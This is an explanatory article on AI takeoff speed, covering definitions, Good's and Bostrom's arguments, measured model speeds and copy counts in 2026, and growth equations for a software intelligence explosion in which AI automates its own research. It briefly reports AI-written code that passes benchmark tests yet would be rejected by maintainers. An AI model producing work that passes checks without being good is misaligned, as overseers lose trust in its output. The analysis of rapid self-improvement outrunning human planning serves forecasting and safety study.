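# Takeoff speed: could AI systems that work faster than humans speed up their own development?

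## What takeoff speed means and how the argument runs

In AI forecasting, takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence would go from roughly matching people at intellectual work to far surpassing them. Estimates range from days to decades. Takeoff speed matters mostly because it determines how much time governments, companies and the public would have to notice what is happening and respond.

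The main argument for a short takeoff is that AI systems work many times faster than people and can run in huge numbers, so AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development. The argument is about sixty years old. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are still divided over whether such a process is possible, even though ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on it that year.

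### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far surpasses both the best humans and large organizations of them at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period between AGI and ASI.

Others define AGI and ASI differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts AGI at the level of the median human. It requires ASI to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts AGI at the level of a human professional. A lower bar for AGI makes the measured takeoff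 start earlier and last longer, even though the events are the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the thresholds explicit inputs to its model, with AGI at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80 on a capability scale that ends at an "effective frontier". Moving ASI to 0.90 lengthens the modeled takeoff without changing the model's account of how AI improves.

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next, whether or not humans still take part. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term just as broadly, including cases where people do almost all the work or the gains quickly taper off. So recursive self-improvement in this sense has already begun, and it need not lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid escalation of AI capabilities.

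AI companies use computing power, or compute, to train models, run them, and test research ideas. These uses are called training compute, inference compute, and experiment compute. The amount of inference compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once and how fast each one goes. A chip can't do more than one of these jobs at a time, so once AI systems are the researchers, running them takes up chips that could otherwise be used for training or experiments.

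Progress can come from hardware (more or better chips) or from software (better algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same chips). Davidson multiplies the two into a single quantity called effective compute, so a tenfold improvement in software counts the same as having ten times as much computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, with wide uncertainty on every factor. The split between hardware and software matters for takeoff because a better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as somebody has written it, while new chips need factories and electricity.

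Software progress can either make an AI system smarter or reduce the compute it needs to run. If it needs less compute, the same chips can run more copies, and the company gets more labor of the same quality. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind an efficiency explosion or labor explosion. He points out that recent models borrowed from economics often describe only this kind of growth and leave out the case where the systems get smarter. Whether an enormous workforce of AGIs would amount to superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, provided that together they outperform large groups of experts.

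### Rival measures of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how long it takes to go from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

Davidson measures an earlier period. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would find the switch profitable and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to run all the copies needed to replace the people now doing the work. Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought 5 percent too low, because a one-off success such as automated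 driving might account for it, and 50 percent too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. He roughly estimates that AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. His measure ends about where Bostrom's begins, so it would be misleading to use one man's number to answer the other's question.

A third measure uses economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast by ordinary standards. AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for abrupt growth on any timescale, where output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, most likely another between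 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none since. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but the search suggests that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be highly unusual.

Steady growth in AI can also have little visible effect on total economic output until very late. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. In a made-up example, AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year while the rest stands still. Total output then rises by about 1 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second and 82 percent in the third, and in the fourth it multiplies more than fivefold. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, since no four-year doubling came first, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

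Two people can therefore agree on every event and still disagree about whether takeoff is fast. Suppose AI reaches Davidson's 20 percent mark, becomes AGI five years later, and becomes superintelligent ten months after that, all inside a company that keeps its best systems to itself. Takeoff lasted ten months by Bostrom's definition, which makes it moderate, and five years by Davidson's, which ends at AGI. Someone watching world output might see little change until the company releases its systems, and then a fast takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects rival definitions because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turned out, when pressed, to mean something unexpected.

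The words "slow" and "fast" also lead people to confuse the shape of progress with its date. In a gradual takeoff, AI contributes to AI research early on, so capabilities may be higher at every point than in a world where AI helps only near the end. The "slow" path could reach superintelligence sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Better vocabulary would not end the argument, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider debate over AGI forecasts for the research organization RAND, found that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they share definitions.

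From here on, takeoff speed means the time from AGI to superintelligence, as in Bostrom's measure. AI could do all of the research during this period, so the argument from speed should apply most strongly here, if it applies at all. The measure also leaves aside how quickly businesses adopt AI, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a separate question. But Davidson thinks the more important disagreement is about the earlier period, when AI is below human level but already has a huge impact. The starting point is also hard to identify, since Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because AI will have pulled ahead on those while catching up on the rest.

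### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

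Good also thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, but he gave no calculation. He was more careful about speed. He expected computer pulses to run about a million times as fast as the brain's, but noted that the brain does vastly more in parallel than any computer of the time, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too.

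Good's argument assumes that each machine can design a better one, but it doesn't specify how much better or how long the work takes. Self-improvement could continue forever without an explosion. If the first machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable, the next manages 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain never gets much past 21 percent.

Bostrom's ratio puts the missing quantities in. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, gives it as:

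$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the resistance that effort meets. If both double, progress continues at the old rate. For progress to accelerate, effort has to grow faster than resistance, a relationship economists write as a growth equation. Bostrom expected effort to rise after the system reached human level, first because success would attract money and people, and then because the system would pass a point he called crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. He also thought resistance might fall. A new system could read the whole internet, its owners could buy it far more hardware, or one last missing insight could make the rest of the system work.

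The reading guide and its discussion dispute both halves of Bostrom's case. They argue that the easy gains from reading and from buying hardware can be made only once, and that developers will probably have used them up before AI reaches human level. This has held up fairly well, at least for reading. Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as able to memorize large parts of the internet, and the supply of such text as nearly exhausted. Bostrom's case then depends mainly on effort and on how soon crossover comes. The guide illustrates the scale of feedback with Google. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10 percent faster saves them 0.05 percent of their time, which is almost no feedback. Improving a product does little to speed up the next improvement until the product does most of its makers' work, which a search engine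 never will but an AI system that can do research might.

### The six premises

Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio leave much unstated. A full argument that takeoff would be too short for people to plan during it needs something like the following.

1. AI can do AI research. For the research AI does now, this is a matter of measurement. Ord's examples include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve them. That AI will come to do all of the research, including the choice of what to work on, is extrapolation.

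2. AI works faster than people, or in greater numbers. This is the most measurable premise of the six, since anyone with access can time a model and work out how many copies a stock of chips will run. Software also copies exactly, along with whatever it has learned. The catch is that the measurements apply to existing systems, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced ones might need much more compute.

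3. More research labor means faster progress. Here there is historical data, and it is mixed. The guide to Bostrom's chapter compares public funding for renewable energy, which jumped around 1980, with several measures of how the technologies improved, and finds surprisingly little connection. One field proves little, and money is not the same thing as labor. Still, no field has ever seen its workforce grow a thousandfold in a year, so any claim about what would happen then is extrapolation.

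4. The gain outruns the growing difficulty of research. Easy ideas tend to go first. Economists can estimate from past records how quickly a field gets harder, so there is something to measure, but the premise needs the estimate to hold for research far beyond anything in those records.

5. No delay or shortage stops the loop before superintelligence. People can measure how long a training run takes today, or how many chips the factories turn out. Whether very capable AI would find ways around such limits is extrapolation, and probably the purest case of it in the argument. Genewein and colleagues note that fully automated research would still have to wait for training runs, experiments and new hardware, and that self-improving loops often level off. They expect growth to flatten eventually, as it does in natural systems, but nobody knows at what level.

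6. Human planning cannot run at that pace. How long it takes to pass a law or test a system for safety is on record. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects problems to arrive far faster than human institutions were built to handle, and Ord worries that capabilities would speed up more than safety research or deliberation inside the companies. But the pace itself comes from the other five premises, so any extrapolation in them carries over. It also makes a difference whether people plan beforehand, and whether they can use AI to plan faster.

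The argument can survive without ever-accelerating progress if the initial jump is large and the distance from AGI to superintelligence is short, which makes its chain of six steps somewhat less fragile than it looks. Suppose superintelligence lies ten years beyond AGI at the pace of human researchers, and AGI makes capabilities improve ten times as fast. Takeoff then lasts one year, even if the speed-up never grows. But the jump has to be in the pace of progress. Researchers who get through ten times as much work (a labor speed-up of ten) may produce a much smaller progress speed-up, because much of what they need, above all chips, has not increased to match.

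## How much faster than humans AI systems work

People use "faster" to mean three different things, and the size of the labor speed-up from AI depends partly on which one they mean. One AI instance may complete its steps in less time than a person would need (serial speed). A company can also run many instances in parallel. Finally, software can work nights and weekends. An AI system that ran nonstop would work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as someone with a 40-hour week, even if it worked no faster per hour.

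Multiplying speed, working hours and number of copies gives a figure for total output. That figure is right for work that divides neatly, such as answering a million customers, but it can mislead badly when each step depends on the one before. Higher speed and longer hours make such a sequence finish sooner, but extra copies don't.

### How a model writes, and what sets its speed

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To write, a model calculates how likely every possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it must write one token at a time. Reading is faster because the whole text is already available and the chips can process many tokens at once. A model can read a long report in seconds.

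To generate each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. A larger model has more parameters to fetch, so it tends to run slower on the same chips. Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, measured OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 1,200 words a minute and the more capable GPT-4 at 370. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, a comparison by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows the same pattern in 2026, with the less capable GLM-5.2 at 141 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.

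Larger models tend to run more slowly, but not always. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, Fable runs at 66 tokens a second and Opus, the cheaper of the two, at 57. Leading companies rarely disclose how large their models are, so outsiders have to guess from the price and from how a model feels to use. The developer Simon Willison wrote of an earlier Fable model that "it feels big". Engineering can also speed up a model after its release. By the time Steinhardt published, GPT-4 had already sped up from 370 to about 540 words a minute.

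Speed also depends on how operators run the model. Fetching the parameters takes the same time whether the chips use them for one customer or a hundred, so operators usually process many requests together. This raises total output but makes each customer wait a little longer for every token. Operators can also speed up a single copy by spreading it over more chips. Steinhardt estimates that an operator can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, 125 copies working at five times human speed become one copy working at 125 times human speed, and total output falls to a fifth.

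According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can get up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price. By Steinhardt's formula, a 2.5-fold speedup should multiply the cost per token by about 1.6. The price increase is fairly close to that estimate, although price is a poor measure of what a system costs to run.

### Measured speeds in late 2026

Artificial Analysis runs models through its Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests of knowledge, coding and science, and times them. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *GPT-6 Astra*. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

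| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 103 | 44.1 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 45 | 19.2 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 46 | 6.6 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 49 | 3.1 | 43 |

At max effort, Fable 5.2 writes more than twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra but takes more than twice as long per task because it writes about five times as much. It produced 275 million tokens over the whole index, while Astra produced 54 million. At max effort, Fable takes almost four minutes to begin its answer to a question. Turning Astra down from max to low effort hardly changes its tokens per second, but it cuts the time per task to a sixth and lowers its index score by 14 points. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had also found that some models need three to five times as many tokens per task as others.

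Tokens per second is therefore a bad measure of how fast a model works, though it's the easiest to find. It also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on effort, for a model released only in September. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic puts the speed improvement at up to 30 percent, but the measured gain at max effort is closer to 50 percent.

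The minutes in the table cover only the model's own computing. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, also has to start programs, wait for them to finish and read the results. Suppose an agent spends 10 minutes of every hour writing tokens and 50 minutes waiting for tests to run. With a model ten times as fast, it would finish the same work in 51 minutes, compared with 35 minutes if the tests ran twice as fast instead.

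When an AI system operates a computer, it makes more sense to count actions per minute, such as commands or mouse clicks. This rate depends partly on software that isn't AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task for the new model in simulations on a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, down from roughly 75 for the previous model. OpenAI also updated the harness, the software that connects the model to the screen and its tools. On a separate set of web tasks, the new model and harness together finished 1.9 times as fast as the old pair.

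### Sixty times human speed, or six

Fable 5.2's measured speed is close to 100 tokens a second, or about 6,000 a minute. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay collection *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. By that estimate, the model works about 60 times as fast as a person.

A second measure gives a speedup one-tenth as large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) equates a researcher's eight-hour day with 500,000 tokens, or about 1,040 a minute, which makes the same model a little under 6 times as fast as the researcher. Steinhardt's figure for human thought, 380 words or about 500 tokens a minute, falls between the two measures and makes the model 12 times as fast.

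The two extreme figures differ because they measure different things. Aschenbrenner guessed how many tokens a person thinks, and suggested the reader's own inner monologue as a rough guide. Chan and colleagues counted the tokens a model writes when it attempts a day's worth of research. They used a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote half a million tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute would get through only 48,000 in eight hours. Together, the two figures imply that a model writes about ten tokens for every one a person would think. This seems plausible, because models write out dead ends, drafts of code and checks that an experienced researcher would do without words or know to skip.

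For questions about research, the larger count is the better measure because it ties tokens to a day's work. It is still imprecise, since a model can write half a million tokens in eight hours without producing what a good researcher would have produced. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. If a researcher's day takes 50,000 tokens, the model works 58 times as fast as the person, almost exactly what Aschenbrenner's measure gives. If it takes 5 million, the model is slower than the person, needing 14 hours to do an eight-hour day's work.

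Both older forecasts of AI speed now look about right. Steinhardt expected the models of 2030 to run at 5 times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. On Steinhardt's measure, GPT-6 Astra already runs at 5 times human speed and Fable 5.2 at 12 times. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to reach 100 times human speed soon after they first appeared, each doing a year's work in a few days. On Aschenbrenner's measure, Fable 5.2 runs at about 62 times human speed, and the fast mode could raise that above 150.

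Yet Chan and colleagues describe the best AI systems of 2026 as completing research tasks that take experts hours to days. They tentatively extrapolate that AI systems will complete months-long projects by mid-2028. Aschenbrenner had in mind systems good enough to replace a researcher, so this doesn't refute the forecast. But speed doesn't help a model with tasks it can't do, and a model can evidently reach the token speed years before it can do the year's work. Steinhardt warned about this in 2023, and preferred to think of a future model as a "sped-up worker" with an odd mix of skills rather than a sped-up human.

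### Twenty million researchers

Estimates of how many copies a company could run are larger still. Aschenbrenner assumed there would be tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, each renting for about a dollar an hour. At OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4 Turbo, 3 cents per thousand tokens, he calculated that the rent on those chips would buy about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour, that is the output of 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips are set aside for experiments.

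Aschenbrenner then used Steinhardt's formula to trade copies for speed, and estimated about a million researchers working at 100 times human speed. That number looks too high. The 100 million figure measures total output, which only 20 million copies could produce if each ran at 5 times human speed. Replacing every 125 of those copies with one fast copy leaves 160,000.

Chan and colleagues do a similar sum with compute that exists today. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. Dividing by the tokens in a researcher's day gives

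$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens a day}}{5\times 10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2\times 10^{7}\ \text{researchers},$$

or 20 million, with the same tenfold error either way, so anything from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands. Aschenbrenner's yardstick would turn the same 10¹³ tokens into about 200 million researchers, the top of the range. Steinhardt had forecast in 2023 that the compute used to train a model in 2030 would run about 1.5 million copies at human speed.

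The 20 million are units of work, which a little over a million instances could supply if each wrote 100 tokens a second around the clock. Each instance would produce 8.6 million tokens a day, enough for 17 researcher-days.

The estimate assumes that OpenAI would put all of its inference compute into research, which would mean it stopped serving customers. It also assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, an assumption Chan and colleagues state explicitly. Most importantly, the calculation counts tokens without accounting for their quality, so it would give the same figure of 20 million for a model that couldn't do research at all.

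Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen once AI reaches expert level, which they don't think it has done yet. They note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. They also doubt whether any number of mediocre researchers could replace one brilliant one. If they are right, an early workforce of 20 million copies might contribute much less than its size suggests, and a small improvement in quality could be worth more than another 20 million.

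The cost of running copies, at least, is falling fast. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model tested in November, matches the score of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. So in under three months, the same money came to buy six or seven times as many tasks of about the same quality. Some of that gain may come from OpenAI accepting a lower profit, but a company that gets even half of it by using less compute could run three times as many copies on the chips it already has.

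### Why speed is worth more than numbers

Twenty million researchers would not make discoveries 20 million times as fast as one. Some would repeat each other's work, and others would have to wait for results they needed. Economists describe the loss with an exponent, written λ (lambda), which stands for the returns to parallel work. In a simple version,

$$\text{pace of research} = \text{speed} \times \text{copies}^{\lambda}.$$

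Doubling the number of copies doubles the pace of research if λ, the exponent on the number of copies, is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. Speed has no exponent because faster thinking shortens every step of thought, including steps that have to come one after another. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, 100 copies at human speed make research go 10 times as fast as one copy at human speed would, while a single copy at 100 times human speed makes it go 100 times as fast, though the total amount of thinking is the same. The formula leaves out experiments and everything else that takes time besides thinking.

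An operator with a fixed stock of chips could use the formula to decide between speed and numbers. Under Steinhardt's exchange rate, swapping copies for speed multiplies the pace by k² for the extra speed and divides it by k³ raised to the power λ for the lost copies:

$$\frac{k^{2}}{k^{3\lambda}} = k^{\,2-3\lambda}.$$

With λ at 0.5 and k at 5, research goes about 2.2 times as fast, even though the chips produce only a fifth as many tokens. The swap speeds up research whenever λ is below two thirds. Anthropic's fast mode has a similar threshold, about 0.57, because the same money buys half as many tokens, from a fifth as many instances, each 2.5 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the fast mode "a remarkably good deal". Whether it is one for a research team would depend on how well the team's work divides among parallel instances.

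Nobody knows λ well. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. If λ were that high, 100 copies would make faster progress than one copy running at 100 times the speed.

There are good reasons to think it's too high. The estimates measure research labor by counting people who published papers, which is a crude proxy. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips instead. The estimates also can't show whether working faster helps more than adding researchers, because the model behind them combines both into "effective" labor.

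Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for enormous workforces. Aschenbrenner himself guessed that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, mainly because the researchers would be short of chips for experiments. That implies a λ of about 0.17, including the effect of the chip shortage, which is far below 1.40. A value below 1 does seem much more likely for millions of copies than for a few hundred people, since a research field has only so many promising ideas to pursue at once.

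### Fast work in 2026

In October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* described how an internal Claude model had worked out, in under half an hour, where the "seed" numbers behind widely used US cryptography standards came from. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator whose starting value came from the clock. People had posed the question, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier.

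The ratio of three years to half an hour, about 50,000, is a poor measure of how much faster the model worked, because the model also looked in the right place. The human searchers had been following an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Valsorda could confirm the model's answer by reproducing it.

In July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how one engineer supervising Claude had moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could type, let alone check. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November, describes a slower case, in which GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's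 support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By that estimate, the project finished three to seven times faster, and the saving in labor was much larger because one engineer did most of what would have taken a whole team.

Small jobs take even less time. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a set of 21 programming tasks for websites built with the Rails framework and ran each task three times. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs. The median time was 5.4 minutes, and the total cost was $75.

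In all these tasks, somebody else had chosen the goal, and there was a fairly quick way to check the work. An engineer can compare a rewritten program with the original, and anyone can check whether a proposed method reproduces a known number. Steinhardt predicted in 2023 that fast AI would help most where the model has the right skills, can quickly collect any data it needs, and can either split the job into reliable parts or get automatic feedback. Mathematics meets all three conditions, as do large parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster without changing its results. It's reasonable to expect speeds like those in the 2026 cases for these parts of AI research.

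Open-ended research is harder to judge, because work that passes a test may still not be any good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Notes* that, as of March 2026, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in a widely used benchmark. Code is comparatively easy to check, whereas a research finding may not be tested until months later, when somebody tries to build on it.

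A discovery that Anthropic announced in September shows how hard it is to compare the speed of AI systems with that of humans. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. They worked about 20,000 agent-hours in total, which is about ten years of one person's working time. But CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He also thought it likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The search was fast, but how much of the discovery belongs to the agents is in dispute,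 and finding out what the enzymes do will take laboratory work.

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI systems can choose what to work on. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted which research ideas would succeed more accurately than experts did, at least in some situations. They also mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. But we can't tell from these cases how fast AI systems could make such choices. If an agent finishes a piece of research in five minutes and a person then needs an hour to decide whether it is worth keeping, that person can use only one result an hour, however fast the agent becomes.

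## How faster research feeds back into AI progress

When AI systems take over all of a company's AI research, progress should speed up sharply, because there are so many of them and they work so fast. Suppose they then find an algorithm that lets the same chips run twice as many copies. The company now has twice as many researchers looking for the next improvement, but the easiest improvements are gone. Progress keeps accelerating only if such discoveries enlarge the workforce faster than research gets harder. In that case, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even without more chips. This acceleration through better software alone is called a software intelligence explosion.

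Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with made-up numbers. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples with each doubling while the number of systems only doubles.

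If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two systems write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four systems write the following four and a half in about five weeks. The intervals keep shrinking, and their total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Between these two cases is the one where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months.

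### The growth equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is software quality, or roughly how much a company gets out of each chip. E is research labor, which combines the number of researchers with how fast and how well they work. λ is again the returns to parallel work. The new exponent, β, represents how new ideas get harder to find. Ord describes λ as "stepping on toes", because researchers get in each other's way, and β as "fishing out", because they find the easy ideas first. The equation leaves out data and the compute that experiments need.

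Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

If labor stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. With β at 1, for example, software that is twice as good improves half as fast in percentage terms. But under full automation labor doesn't stay the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

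$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β. This is usually expressed using the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

If research effort and software quality both grow steadily, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of effort. This holds even when people do the research, so it may be possible to estimate r before AI takes over the work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate in *Estimating Idea Production* that productivity in the whole US economy grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15 percent, which makes r low, at about 0.27. If AI software were like the rest of the economy, automating the research would produce a burst of progress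 that soon faded.

The table below shows the effect of different values of r if the first doubling of software quality after full automation took a month. The rows for 0.7 and 3 follow Forethought, and λ is 1 in every row.

| r | Length of successive doublings, in days | Result according to the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 32 times better after ten months, then ever slower |
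| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | About 4,000 times better after a year |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | Growth without limit before day 82 |

Even when progress fades, it is fast at first. Forethought very roughly compares a thirtyfold gain in a year with the current pace of AI progress, including the contribution of new chips. Here the gain would come from software alone, when AI could already do all AI research. So r below 1 rules out continuing acceleration, but not a short takeoff if superintelligence is only a few doublings beyond AGI.

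The infinite growth in the last row should not be taken literally. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models takes it that way, since they expect something to break the pattern first. At the physical limits of what a given stock of chips can do, further research would not help and r would be 0. But those limits could be far away. People are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and Forethought sees no good reason to think the limits lie just above the first AI systems that can replace people.

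Progress can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A log(A), growth outpaces every exponential curve but never reaches infinity. The equation with exponents doesn't allow for this possibility, and its popularity comes partly from convenience. (Ord also uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

### Estimates of r

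The most widely used estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a post for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each subfield, they needed the growth of software quality and of research labor.

Ho and Whitfill measured software quality by training efficiency. If the models of 2025 need a third as much training compute as those of 2024 to perform equally well, software quality has tripled. As a proxy for labor, they used the number of papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Chan and colleagues describe the proxy as the number of different authors, but that is what Erdil and colleagues counted in the earlier work that Ho and Whitfill build on.

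For each subfield, the software data amount to a single average growth rate. To estimate r from that rate, Ho and Whitfill used a statistical method from Erdil and colleagues, which starts with a very wide range of possible values (a 90 percent interval for r of about 0.03 to 37) and then favors those that fit the data. Even one observation narrows the range a lot. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so even its low end is slightly above the threshold. The intervals for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

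These results favor acceleration, but Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure, and it doesn't. Instead of counting papers, they looked at OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. In that period OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. In the continuous growth rates that economists use, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so Ho and Whitfill gave it two thirds of the weight:

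$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3 + 0.33\times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get almost the same answer from more recent figures. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs, again including compute, both triple each year, so r equals 1. In both calculations, part of past progress comes from growth in chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, the return to extra labor alone would be lower.

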